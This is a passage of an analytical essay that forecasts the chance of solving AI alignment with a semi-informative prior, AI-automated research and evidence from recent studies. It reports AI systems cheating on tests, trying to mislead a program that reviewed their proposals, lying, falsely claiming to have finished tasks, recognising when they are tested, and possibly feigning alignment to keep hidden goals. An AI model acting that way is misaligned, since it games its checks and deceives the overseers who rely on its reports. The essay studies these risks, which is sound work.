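The field's future growth moderately affects the estimate. *How hard a problem is alignment* argues that the field should aim to grow by 50% a year, and notes that applications to some training programmes have more than doubled in a year. The next table shows the chance of solving alignment by the end of 2036, assuming growth of 25% a year until the end of 2026 and a first-trial probability of 1/300.

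| Growth in the number of researchers after 2026 | Researchers in 2036 compared with 2026 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | the same | 7% |
| 25% a year | 9 times | 13% |
| 50% a year | 58 times | 19% |

Even if nobody else joins the field, the forecast is twice the calendar-year figure, because the people already working in it would more than triple total research in ten years. In the fastest-growth case, the workforce grows 58-fold but the forecast less than triples. Rapid growth has a limited effect because each doubling of total research adds the same number of trials in this model.

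### Does the work of AI systems count?

These figures count only human researchers. AI systems now do some alignment research too, and counting their work could raise the forecast further.

The best evidence is an experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which was published through Anthropic in August 2026. They chose ten faults that public tests can measure, including deception, agreeing with users to flatter them, and giving in to requests designed to get around a model's safety training. For each fault, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way of training a small language model to reduce the fault, tried it, and shared the score with the others before its next attempt.

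The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also improved results on a test they had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea in every case, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

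This comparison favours the agents. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could try about 150 methods for each fault and keep the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the chosen method is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. But starting agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests the agents could manage this kind of work without expert direction.

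The experiment itself adds almost nothing to a total of 10,000 researcher-years. Five agents worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten faults, which makes at most 2,400 hours, or a little over one researcher-year. Counting ideas instead of hours gives more than six researcher-years, assuming each of the agents' roughly 1,600 methods would have taken a person eight hours.

Cheap AI agents could make the future total of researcher-years much larger. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training the models, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At that rate, a year's pay for 600 researchers would be about $180 million, enough to buy 22,500 years of agent work. If each of those years counted as a researcher-year, the total would more than triple in a single year. With a 2014 start and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success in that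 year would be about 7%, compared with 1.4% from human research alone.

The following table shows how much AI work could raise the forecast for 2036. It uses the same inputs as the 13% estimate and multiplies total research at the end of the decade.

| Total research by the end of 2036 | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| From people alone | 13% |
| 10 times as much | 23% |
| 100 times as much | 31% |
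| 1,000 times as much | 37% |

Whether a year of agent work should count as a researcher-year depends on the criterion. Much of the work towards the weaker criterion is finding and removing faults that people know how to measure, and the experiment shows that agents can do this. In a further test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, close to the 72% that Anthropic's own full training achieved.

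The case is much weaker for the strong criterion. The agents improved by trying methods and looking at the scores, and the central difficulty with more capable systems is that nobody knows how to score them. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to work on when a fault is too new or too rare to have a test. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another 2026 study in which agents outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This problem is closer to the strong criterion, but the researchers running such a study can still measure how well the strong model does.

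Every winning method the agents found lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults, which the headline results don't show. The methods still passed the check on general ability because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance. A human researcher could easily make the same mistake, but thousands of agents working against the same check could make it much more often.

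People must also spend time checking whether the agents are honest. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 attempts, or 2.4%. In most, the agent retested the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They say these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a system that did try might escape it more often.

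Counting AI work in full when forecasting the weaker criterion is therefore circular. AI work is worth as much as a person's only if people can trust it without redoing it, and the criterion requires that they can trust it. Until then, the field can use only as much AI research as people have time to check. Multiplying the total by ten may be reasonable for measurable faults, but there is little basis yet for multiplying it by 1,000.

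### N and Olah's scale

Alignment researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a diagram of their views on a scale from trivial to impossible, with steam engine, Apollo, and P versus NP in between. Apollo is the American programme that landed people on the Moon. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check.

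Hubinger places alignment near the easy end if it only requires training away faults that people can detect, which is close to the weaker criterion. He thinks the full problem could well be as hard as Apollo, and that researchers have seen little evidence against this because they have only encountered its easier versions.

Comparing the scale with N requires a number for each label. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that making steam engines safe took between 15,000 and 30,000 person-years, spread over two centuries, and that all the rocketry leading up to the Moon landings took about 3.5 million. The steam-engine figure is narrower in scope because it includes only safety work. Both estimates also come from an AI model, so only their rough size is meaningful.

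If people have done 10,000 researcher-years of alignment work so far, 30,000 would be triple that total and 3.5 million would be 350 times it. The table gives the chance that solving alignment takes no more than each amount, using growth of 25% a year since 2014 to count past failures.

| First-trial probability | No more than steam-engine safety | No more than Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 55% |
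| 1/100 | 14% | 46% |
| 1/300 | 7% | 28% |
| 1/1000 | 2% | 12% |

A forecaster who chooses 1/300 therefore gives a 72% chance that alignment is harder than Apollo. Someone who finds that too pessimistic would need a higher first-trial probability for this kind of trial. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that Apollo is a serious possibility could accept anything from 1/300 to 1/50.

The framework's estimate is much less definite than those of most people who use the scale. *How hard a problem is alignment* rates the problem as probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, but no row of the table gives that range a probability above 37%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median total is about 43 billion researcher-years, or more than five years of work by everyone alive. Taken literally, this figure is absurd, and totals that large belong at the "impossible" end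 of the scale.

The scale also stops measuring effort past Apollo. Mathematicians have put only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP, according to the essay, and solving it might take no more work than steam-engine safety did. It is hard because it seems to need a new idea that few people are able to look for. If alignment is like that, hiring more researchers may hardly help, and it is better to define a trial as a calendar year than as a researcher-year. Taking N from the mathematical conjectures in Davidson's reference classes gives a 5% to 7% chance of solving alignment by the end of 2036 if trials start in 2014. This is higher than the 3% from 1/300, so moving alignment along the scale from Apollo to P versus NP doesn't necessarily lower the forecast. But P versus NP is harder than a typical conjecture, so these figures are probably too high for a problem that resembles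 it.

The essay's view of progress implies a much earlier date than the prior does. If 10,000 person-years are 10% to 20% of the work, the total needed is between 50,000 and 100,000. At the essay's growth rate of 20% a year, the field would reach that total in 9 to 13 years. The prior with 1/300 and 25% growth gives a 13% chance that 100,000 person-years will be enough. The difference comes almost entirely from the claim that 10% to 20% of the work is done, which the author admits is a gut feeling.

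One reader of the essay objected that a year of research achieves more today than it did in the nineteenth century, because results spread faster and tools are better. The author replied that the 10% is based mostly on progress in the last five years, so it already accounts for this. That is a fair defense of the projection of when the work will finish, but not of the comparison with steam engines, which treats a year of work in 1850 as equal to one now.

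### OpenAI's four-year aim

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI said it aimed to solve within four years the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would receive 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date.

This aim corresponds to the strong criterion. With v = 1 and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success in those four years was between 1.2% and 1.3% for all three start dates. Counting researcher-years from 2014 with 25% growth raises it to about 6%. If trials are calendar years, a forecaster who started counting in 2022 would have needed a first-trial probability of 1/4 to give the aim an even chance. For a count starting in 2014, no value would have been high enough, because nine failures make the median further wait at least nine years.

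A company can sensibly pursue a goal it expects to miss, so OpenAI's goal was not necessarily a forecast. OpenAI also had information about its own systems that the prior excludes. But anyone who thought in 2023 that the team would probably succeed needed strong evidence of that kind, because neither the history of research nor the growth of the field supported that view.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team that month. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic to continue working on alignment, including using AI systems to do the research.

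The four years end in July 2027, and nobody has shown a method that meets the strong criterion. The prior with 1/300 gives about a 0.2% chance of someone doing so in the remaining nine months. Missing the deadline would be little evidence for 1/300 over 1/100 or 1/1000, because all three made failure almost certain. It would be somewhat stronger evidence against the 1/4 needed for an even chance of success.

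## Whether the framework suits alignment

The estimates for alignment assume that a semi-informative prior suits the problem. Davidson sets out when the framework applies and when it is useful, and alignment meets some of these conditions much better than others.

### Davidson's conditions

The framework applies when forecasters are deeply uncertain how hard a project is, and when the evidence used to set the prior suggests neither a likely duration nor a latest date. Research at the frontier of knowledge often qualifies, because it has few close precedents. Davidson thinks some political questions could qualify too, such as when the United States might have a socialist revolution. The date of the next British general election doesn't qualify, because the election must happen by a known deadline. A project also doesn't qualify if it closely resembles many earlier ones that all took about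 the same time.

Even when the framework applies, a forecaster gains little from it if the excluded evidence is reliable and informative. Evidence is often that good when people can measure both how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. The number of transistors on a chip rose steadily for decades, so extrapolating the trend predicted the next milestone better than any general prior. The framework is also less useful for a project with clear precursors. People would see signs of a large settlement on Mars long before anyone finished it, so the lack of such signs rules out a finished settlement in the near future.

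### The trouble with a latest date

Davidson uses an example about AGI and computing power to show why a latest date matters. Suppose someone is sure that AGI will take more than 10²⁰ FLOP to develop, and 90% confident that it will take no more than 10⁴⁰. Each tenfold increase is a trial, so there are 20 trials between these limits. With v = 1, the chance of success within them is 20/(N − 1 + 20), and setting this to 90% makes N − 1 about 2.2. The chance of AGI by 10²³ FLOP is then 3/5.2, or 57%, and the chance by 10²⁹ is 80%.

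This forecaster claimed to know only that the answer probably lay within a range of 20 orders of magnitude, but the formula puts more than half of the probability in the first three. Because the formula has a long tail, keeping the probability beyond the twentieth trial down to 10% requires a high chance of success near the start. Raising the confidence from 90% to 95% makes this worse by increasing the chance of success in the first tenfold increase from 31% to 49%.

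For such cases, Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude the same probability. Here each gets 4.5%, so the chance of AGI by 10²³ FLOP is only 13.5%. Failure also has opposite effects on the two distributions. The table gives the chance that each tenfold increase succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed.

| Tenfold increase | Semi-informative prior | Log-uniform distribution |
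|---|---|---|
| First | 31% | 4.5% |
| Tenth | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Twentieth | 4.5% | 31% |

The rising column makes sense when the limit is real. Someone who is 90% sure that a key is in one of 20 drawers should think the next drawer more likely to hold it after each empty one. Someone with no reason to believe the key is in the drawers should mainly take each empty drawer as a sign that it may be somewhere else, and the semi-informative prior treats failure the same way.

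The same problem would arise for someone who was 90% sure that researchers would solve alignment within the 20 years after 2026. With calendar-year trials and v = 1, the formula would imply a 50% chance of success by early 2029. If the 90% were spread evenly over the 20 years, the chance wouldn't reach 50% until about 2038, which is probably much closer to what that person believes.

There is no good reason to be 90% sure that alignment will be solved by any particular date. People will need a solution by the time AI becomes more capable than they are, but nothing guarantees that they will have one. A forecaster who expects AI systems that do research to solve it soon after they become available does have a latest date in mind, and shouldn't use the framework. That expectation depends on evidence about AI that the prior excludes, so it doesn't prevent others from applying the framework to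 alignment.

### What makes alignment a good candidate

Alignment easily meets the condition of deep uncertainty, since researchers' estimates of its difficulty range from that of making steam engines safe to that of solving P versus NP. It also has no close precedent. Engineers have made many dangerous machines safe, but none of those machines could recognise when engineers were testing it. Hubinger reports that AI models are getting better at this.

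Researchers also have no agreed measure of progress in alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the word covers several ideals and that work towards one can set back another. For example, training a system to refuse harmful orders might also make it resist correction by its developers. If so, no single score could show whether the change was progress or a setback. The paper also argues that researchers disagree about what is likely to happen as well as about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prioritise something else mostly do so because they find a takeover implausible.

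This supports using a prior that doesn't need a measure of progress, but it makes the prior's output harder to interpret. Two forecasters who both give alignment a 5% chance of being solved by 2036 may have different events in mind. They can fix this by stating a criterion, though they may then find that they were discussing different goals.

The framework also helps correct the common mistake of concluding that alignment is hopeless because no one has solved it yet. The field is so young that its failures are almost no evidence of that. If N is 100 and v is 1, the 12 years of failure since 2014 lower the estimated yearly chance of a solution from 1/100 to 1/112. Someone who began with a 20% weight on alignment being impossible should now raise it to 22%.

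Pessimists who think the problem has no solution therefore need another argument. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes that position in its title and questions whether particular technical approaches are worth the opportunities given up for them. A sound proof of impossibility would be far stronger evidence than 12 years of failure. Davidson's rules exclude computer science theorems from the prior, so a forecaster would have to account for the proof after calculating the prior, or ignore the prior altogether.

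### Success in degrees

Davidson's formula requires a goal that people either have or haven't reached, but alignment may never have a clear moment of success. Cancer research has the same problem, since treatments have greatly improved survival but nobody could name a day on which doctors cured cancer.

*What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines a solution partly as becoming able to get "some significant portion" of the benefits of superintelligent AI from some of the AI agents that could provide them. This standard is sensible for most purposes, since people could do very well without perfect alignment. But two forecasters could agree about everything that had happened and still disagree about whether the portion was significant.

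A more precise criterion removes the ambiguity but discards useful information. Suppose a new method lowers the chance that an advanced system is dangerously misaligned from 20% to 5%. This solves the problem if the criterion is a chance below 10%, but not if it is a chance below 1%, even though the method has removed three quarters of the risk. A forecast for the 1% criterion doesn't distinguish this outcome from no progress.

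Davidson's reference classes are too coarse for forecasters to set a separate N for each threshold, which would let them describe the whole range of outcomes. The historical record of ambitious scientific goals might help someone choose between 1/100 and 1/1000, but it contains no evidence of how much harder it is to reach 1% than 10%.

### False successes

It may be harder to tell whether a method for aligning very capable systems works than whether an aircraft can fly. The method might appear to work for years, then fail on a system more capable than any its inventors could test.

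*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, examines this possibility. In the plan it considers, each generation of AI agents helps people align the next one, and people release the new generation once the evidence suggests that it isn't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues set aside failures where the agents sabotage the research or where everyone knows that nobody has found a solution. They concentrate on unnoticed errors that lead people to conclude wrongly that the new generation is safe. In Davidson's framework, that outcome would look like a success.

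Errors can go unnoticed because researchers can't directly measure the alignment of a very capable system. It would be too dangerous to give the system a real opportunity to cause serious harm and watch what it did. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the system's alignment.

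Scientists have often made such judgements badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because researchers could keep testing their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe way to do this, since people might release a dangerous system before discovering the mistake.

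Combining several kinds of evidence is less helpful if they share a flaw, as they may. Suppose each of three tests misses a misaligned system 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if half of each test's misses come from the same mistaken assumption, all three miss it at least 5% of the time. An assessment that treated the tests as independent would then understate the risk of missing a misaligned system by a factor of at least 50, even if each test were as accurate as its designers thought.

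Handing more of the research to AI could make errors harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

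The experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents reduced ten measurable faults, could also have produced false successes. In another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they acknowledge that their tests are only substitutes for how models behave in actual use. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, so a developer who applied one of these methods and then continued training could lose the benefit without knowing it.

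False success matters much more for future trials than for past ones. The forecast changes little even if the years since 2014 aren't counted as failures, on the grounds that someone may have found a method that works but that nobody can yet confirm. With N = 100, ignoring all 12 failures raises the chance of success in the ten years after 2026 from 8.3% to 9.2%.

If 8.3% is the chance that researchers will accept some method as a solution, and a third of accepted solutions would be wrong, the chance of a real solution is only 5.5%. The other 2.8% is the chance of a false success, which is arguably worse than a known failure because people would trust systems they shouldn't. We can't estimate the share of false successes from Davidson's reference classes, because it was obvious whether most of the technologies in them worked.

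### A problem that changes

Davidson defends assuming a constant chance of success by arguing that other reasonable curves would give similar forecasts for AGI. This argument assumes that the goal is fixed and that the forecaster doesn't know how difficult it is. But the difficulty of alignment may change as AI systems become more capable.

Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable agents to produce work that is harder for people to evaluate and to have more ways of misbehaving. Hubinger suggests a more specific mechanism. He thinks of a model as able to adopt various characters, including an AI from fiction and the model's prediction of how a real superintelligence would behave. A weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligence, so training that rewards good results discourages this. A stronger model does it better, and training may then favour that character. He argues that today's misaligned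 characters do melodramatic things such as blackmail, whereas later ones could be much better at hiding. A training method that removes today's characters might therefore have no effect on the later ones.

A criterion that covers systems more capable than people avoids some of this difficulty, because it fixes the goal in advance. But developers also need each new generation to be aligned, and a first success doesn't guarantee the next. If each generation independently has a 95% chance of being aligned, the chance that ten in a row are aligned is about 60%. A semi-informative prior only estimates the wait for a first success, so estimating whether later generations will be aligned requires a separate model.

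The chance of success might also rise. Hubinger expects it to become harder to judge models by their behaviour, but sees no similar reason why examining their internal workings must become harder. A more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test without getting better at keeping the pretence out of its thoughts. Researchers can also practise on "model organisms", which are models used to study misalignment under controlled conditions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes these as toy settings where researchers can measure whether a method works. More capable models should make such settings more realistic.

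Moderate changes of this kind shift a ten-year forecast by only a few percentage points. Suppose N is 100, counting starts in 2014, and the rate of trials changes at the end of 2031. If the rate doubles, the chance of success by the end of 2036 rises from 8.3% to 11.9%. If it halves, the chance falls to 6.3%. A forecaster who can't tell whether doubling or halving is more likely loses little accuracy by assuming a constant rate. The assumption is much worse if new systems make existing methods useless, because earlier work would then contribute nothing towards the remaining problem.

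### The evidence the prior leaves out

The prior excludes a great deal of evidence that researchers already have about alignment. Whether it is useful depends on how much this evidence reveals about the hard part of the problem, and researchers disagree about that.

Hubinger's own estimates show how someone can learn from it. At the beginning of 2024, he described three ways in which training might produce misaligned models and gave each a chance of being a catastrophic problem. By November 2025 he had reassessed them as follows:

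- **Learning to predict text.** He had given this a 5% to 10% chance of causing catastrophic misalignment on its own. After developers had trained much larger models without seeing it happen, he lowered the figure to between 1% and 5%.
- **Selecting bad characters.** He had put the risk that reinforcement learning would favour misaligned characters at 10% to 15%. Developers had since met this problem in practice, but only in forms that were easy to detect.
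- **Pursuing long-term goals.** His highest figure, 20% to 25%, was for reinforcement learning on tasks such as running a business for a long time. Gathering resources and influence helps with such tasks, so training might produce systems that seek both and pretend to be aligned in order to keep their goals. He thought developers had done too little of this training to learn much about the risk.

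The evidence had therefore reduced the risk that worried Hubinger least and barely changed the largest one. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagreed that current models reveal so little. The commenter thought these models show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation, and that reinforcement learning probably selects too weakly to overcome the benign tendencies models start with. Hubinger and the commenter both accept that current models behave fairly well, but they disagree about whether much longer training on harder tasks would change that.

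Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, is also more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he recalls that nobody knew whether alignment would survive a large increase in reinforcement learning. Some of the first models to receive a lot of it behaved badly. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in tests, its o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on programming tests. He still concludes that alignment "increasingly looks solvable".

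More recent models still have similar faults. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The two figures measure different kinds of dishonesty, so they don't show which model is better. An optimist can point out that developers can measure these faults and train models to avoid them. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that such behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks, since the most important alignment research will be hard both to do and to check.

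Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents are harder for optimists to explain, because the company's audits had missed the misalignment behind them. The incidents weaken Hubinger's 2025 claim that the misaligned behaviour seen by then was easy to detect. But they don't show that alignment is as hard as he fears, because better audits might have caught the problem while people could still understand everything the models did.

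Developers can already test how well AI agents do alignment research and how often they cheat. These results are too informative to leave out for long when forecasting the weaker criterion, that people can trust AI systems with this research. Someone forecasting the next two or three years should give them more weight than the history of flight or medicine.

For the strong criterion, which covers systems more capable than people, the evidence is much less direct. With N = 300 and a 2014 start, the chance of success in the ten years after 2026 is 3.1%. An optimist who thinks the current evidence is three times as likely if researchers will succeed in that period as if they won't would raise the forecast to 8.8%. A pessimist who thinks the evidence is three times as likely if they will fail would lower the forecast to 1.1%. These are close to the forecasts from N = 100 and N = 1000, so a moderate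 disagreement about the evidence changes the forecast about as much as moving across Davidson's whole preferred range for the first-trial probability.

A real solution would probably have precursors too. Hubinger expects the best evidence that a training method is safe to come from first testing it on model organisms. If a forecaster thinks this testing would take at least three years and hasn't begun for any promising method, the next three years count as failures in advance, which lowers the 3.1% to 2.2%. This adjustment is easier to defend than the factor of three because it requires only a judgement about what researchers haven't yet done.

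### Which comes first

For most practical purposes, when researchers solve alignment matters less than whether they solve it before the AI systems that need it arrive. A solution in 2040 would be in time if those systems arrive in 2060 but too late if they arrive in 2035. A forecast for a fixed year such as 2036 can't show whether the solution will come in time, so a forecaster has to compare two uncertain dates.

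Suppose that systems needing a solution are equally likely to arrive 5, 10 or 20 years after the end of 2026. With N = 100, v = 1 and a 2014 start, alignment research has 12 failures behind it. The chance of solving the problem within the next m years is m/(99 + 12 + m), which gives the following results:

- 5/116, or 4.3%, if the systems arrive in 5 years
- 10/121, or 8.3%, if they arrive in 10 years
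- 20/131, or 15.3%, if they arrive in 20 years

The average chance of success is 9.3%. It falls to 3.6% with N = 300, which suits the strong criterion better. More than half of the 9.3% comes from the case with the latest arrival.

The comparison is very sensitive to the arrival dates. If one ignores the evidence about AI progress and also uses Davidson's calendar-year prior for AGI, with N = 300 and 70 failures by the end of 2026, there is a 69% chance that researchers will solve alignment before AGI arrives. This assumes that the two dates are independent and that a solution becomes necessary when AGI arrives. Even with N = 300 for alignment, the chance is 53%. The prior for AGI puts its arrival so far away that alignment research has centuries to succeed. Anyone who thinks current AI systems make AGI likely within 20 years should reject these figures, however carefully they chose the inputs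 for alignment.

The two dates are also probably not independent, because the same computing power and AI research affect both. More capable models give alignment researchers better systems to study and can do some of their work. If AI progress is fast enough for dangerous systems to arrive in 5 years, alignment research may speed up as well. But rapid progress could also slow alignment research if companies in a race give researchers less computing power and time.

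The next table compares these possibilities, still with N = 100. In the middle column, alignment research speeds up with AI progress, so ten trials take place before the systems arrive, however soon that is. In the last column, faster AI progress slows alignment research, so there is half a trial a year if the systems arrive in 5 years and two a year if they arrive in 20.

| Arrival of systems that need a solution | One trial a year | AI progress speeds up alignment | AI progress slows down alignment |
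|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.3% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 10 years | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 20 years | 15.3% | 8.3% | 26.5% |
| Average | 9.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% |

The averages are fairly similar, but the columns differ greatly in how much slowing AI down would help. With one trial a year, delaying the systems' arrival from 5 years away to 20 more than triples the chance of having a solution in time. If alignment research depends entirely on AI progress, the same delay doesn't change the chance, because researchers get more years but no more trials. If the race is what holds alignment research back, the delay multiplies the chance by 12.

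Progress on alignment can also affect the pace of AI progress. A company that could trust its AI researchers might use them to build more capable systems, which would bring forward the date by which the strong criterion must be met. A company that knew it had no solution might delay its most capable systems, leaving more time to find one. Wrongly believing it had a solution would be especially harmful, because the company would then see no reason to delay when the extra years were most needed.
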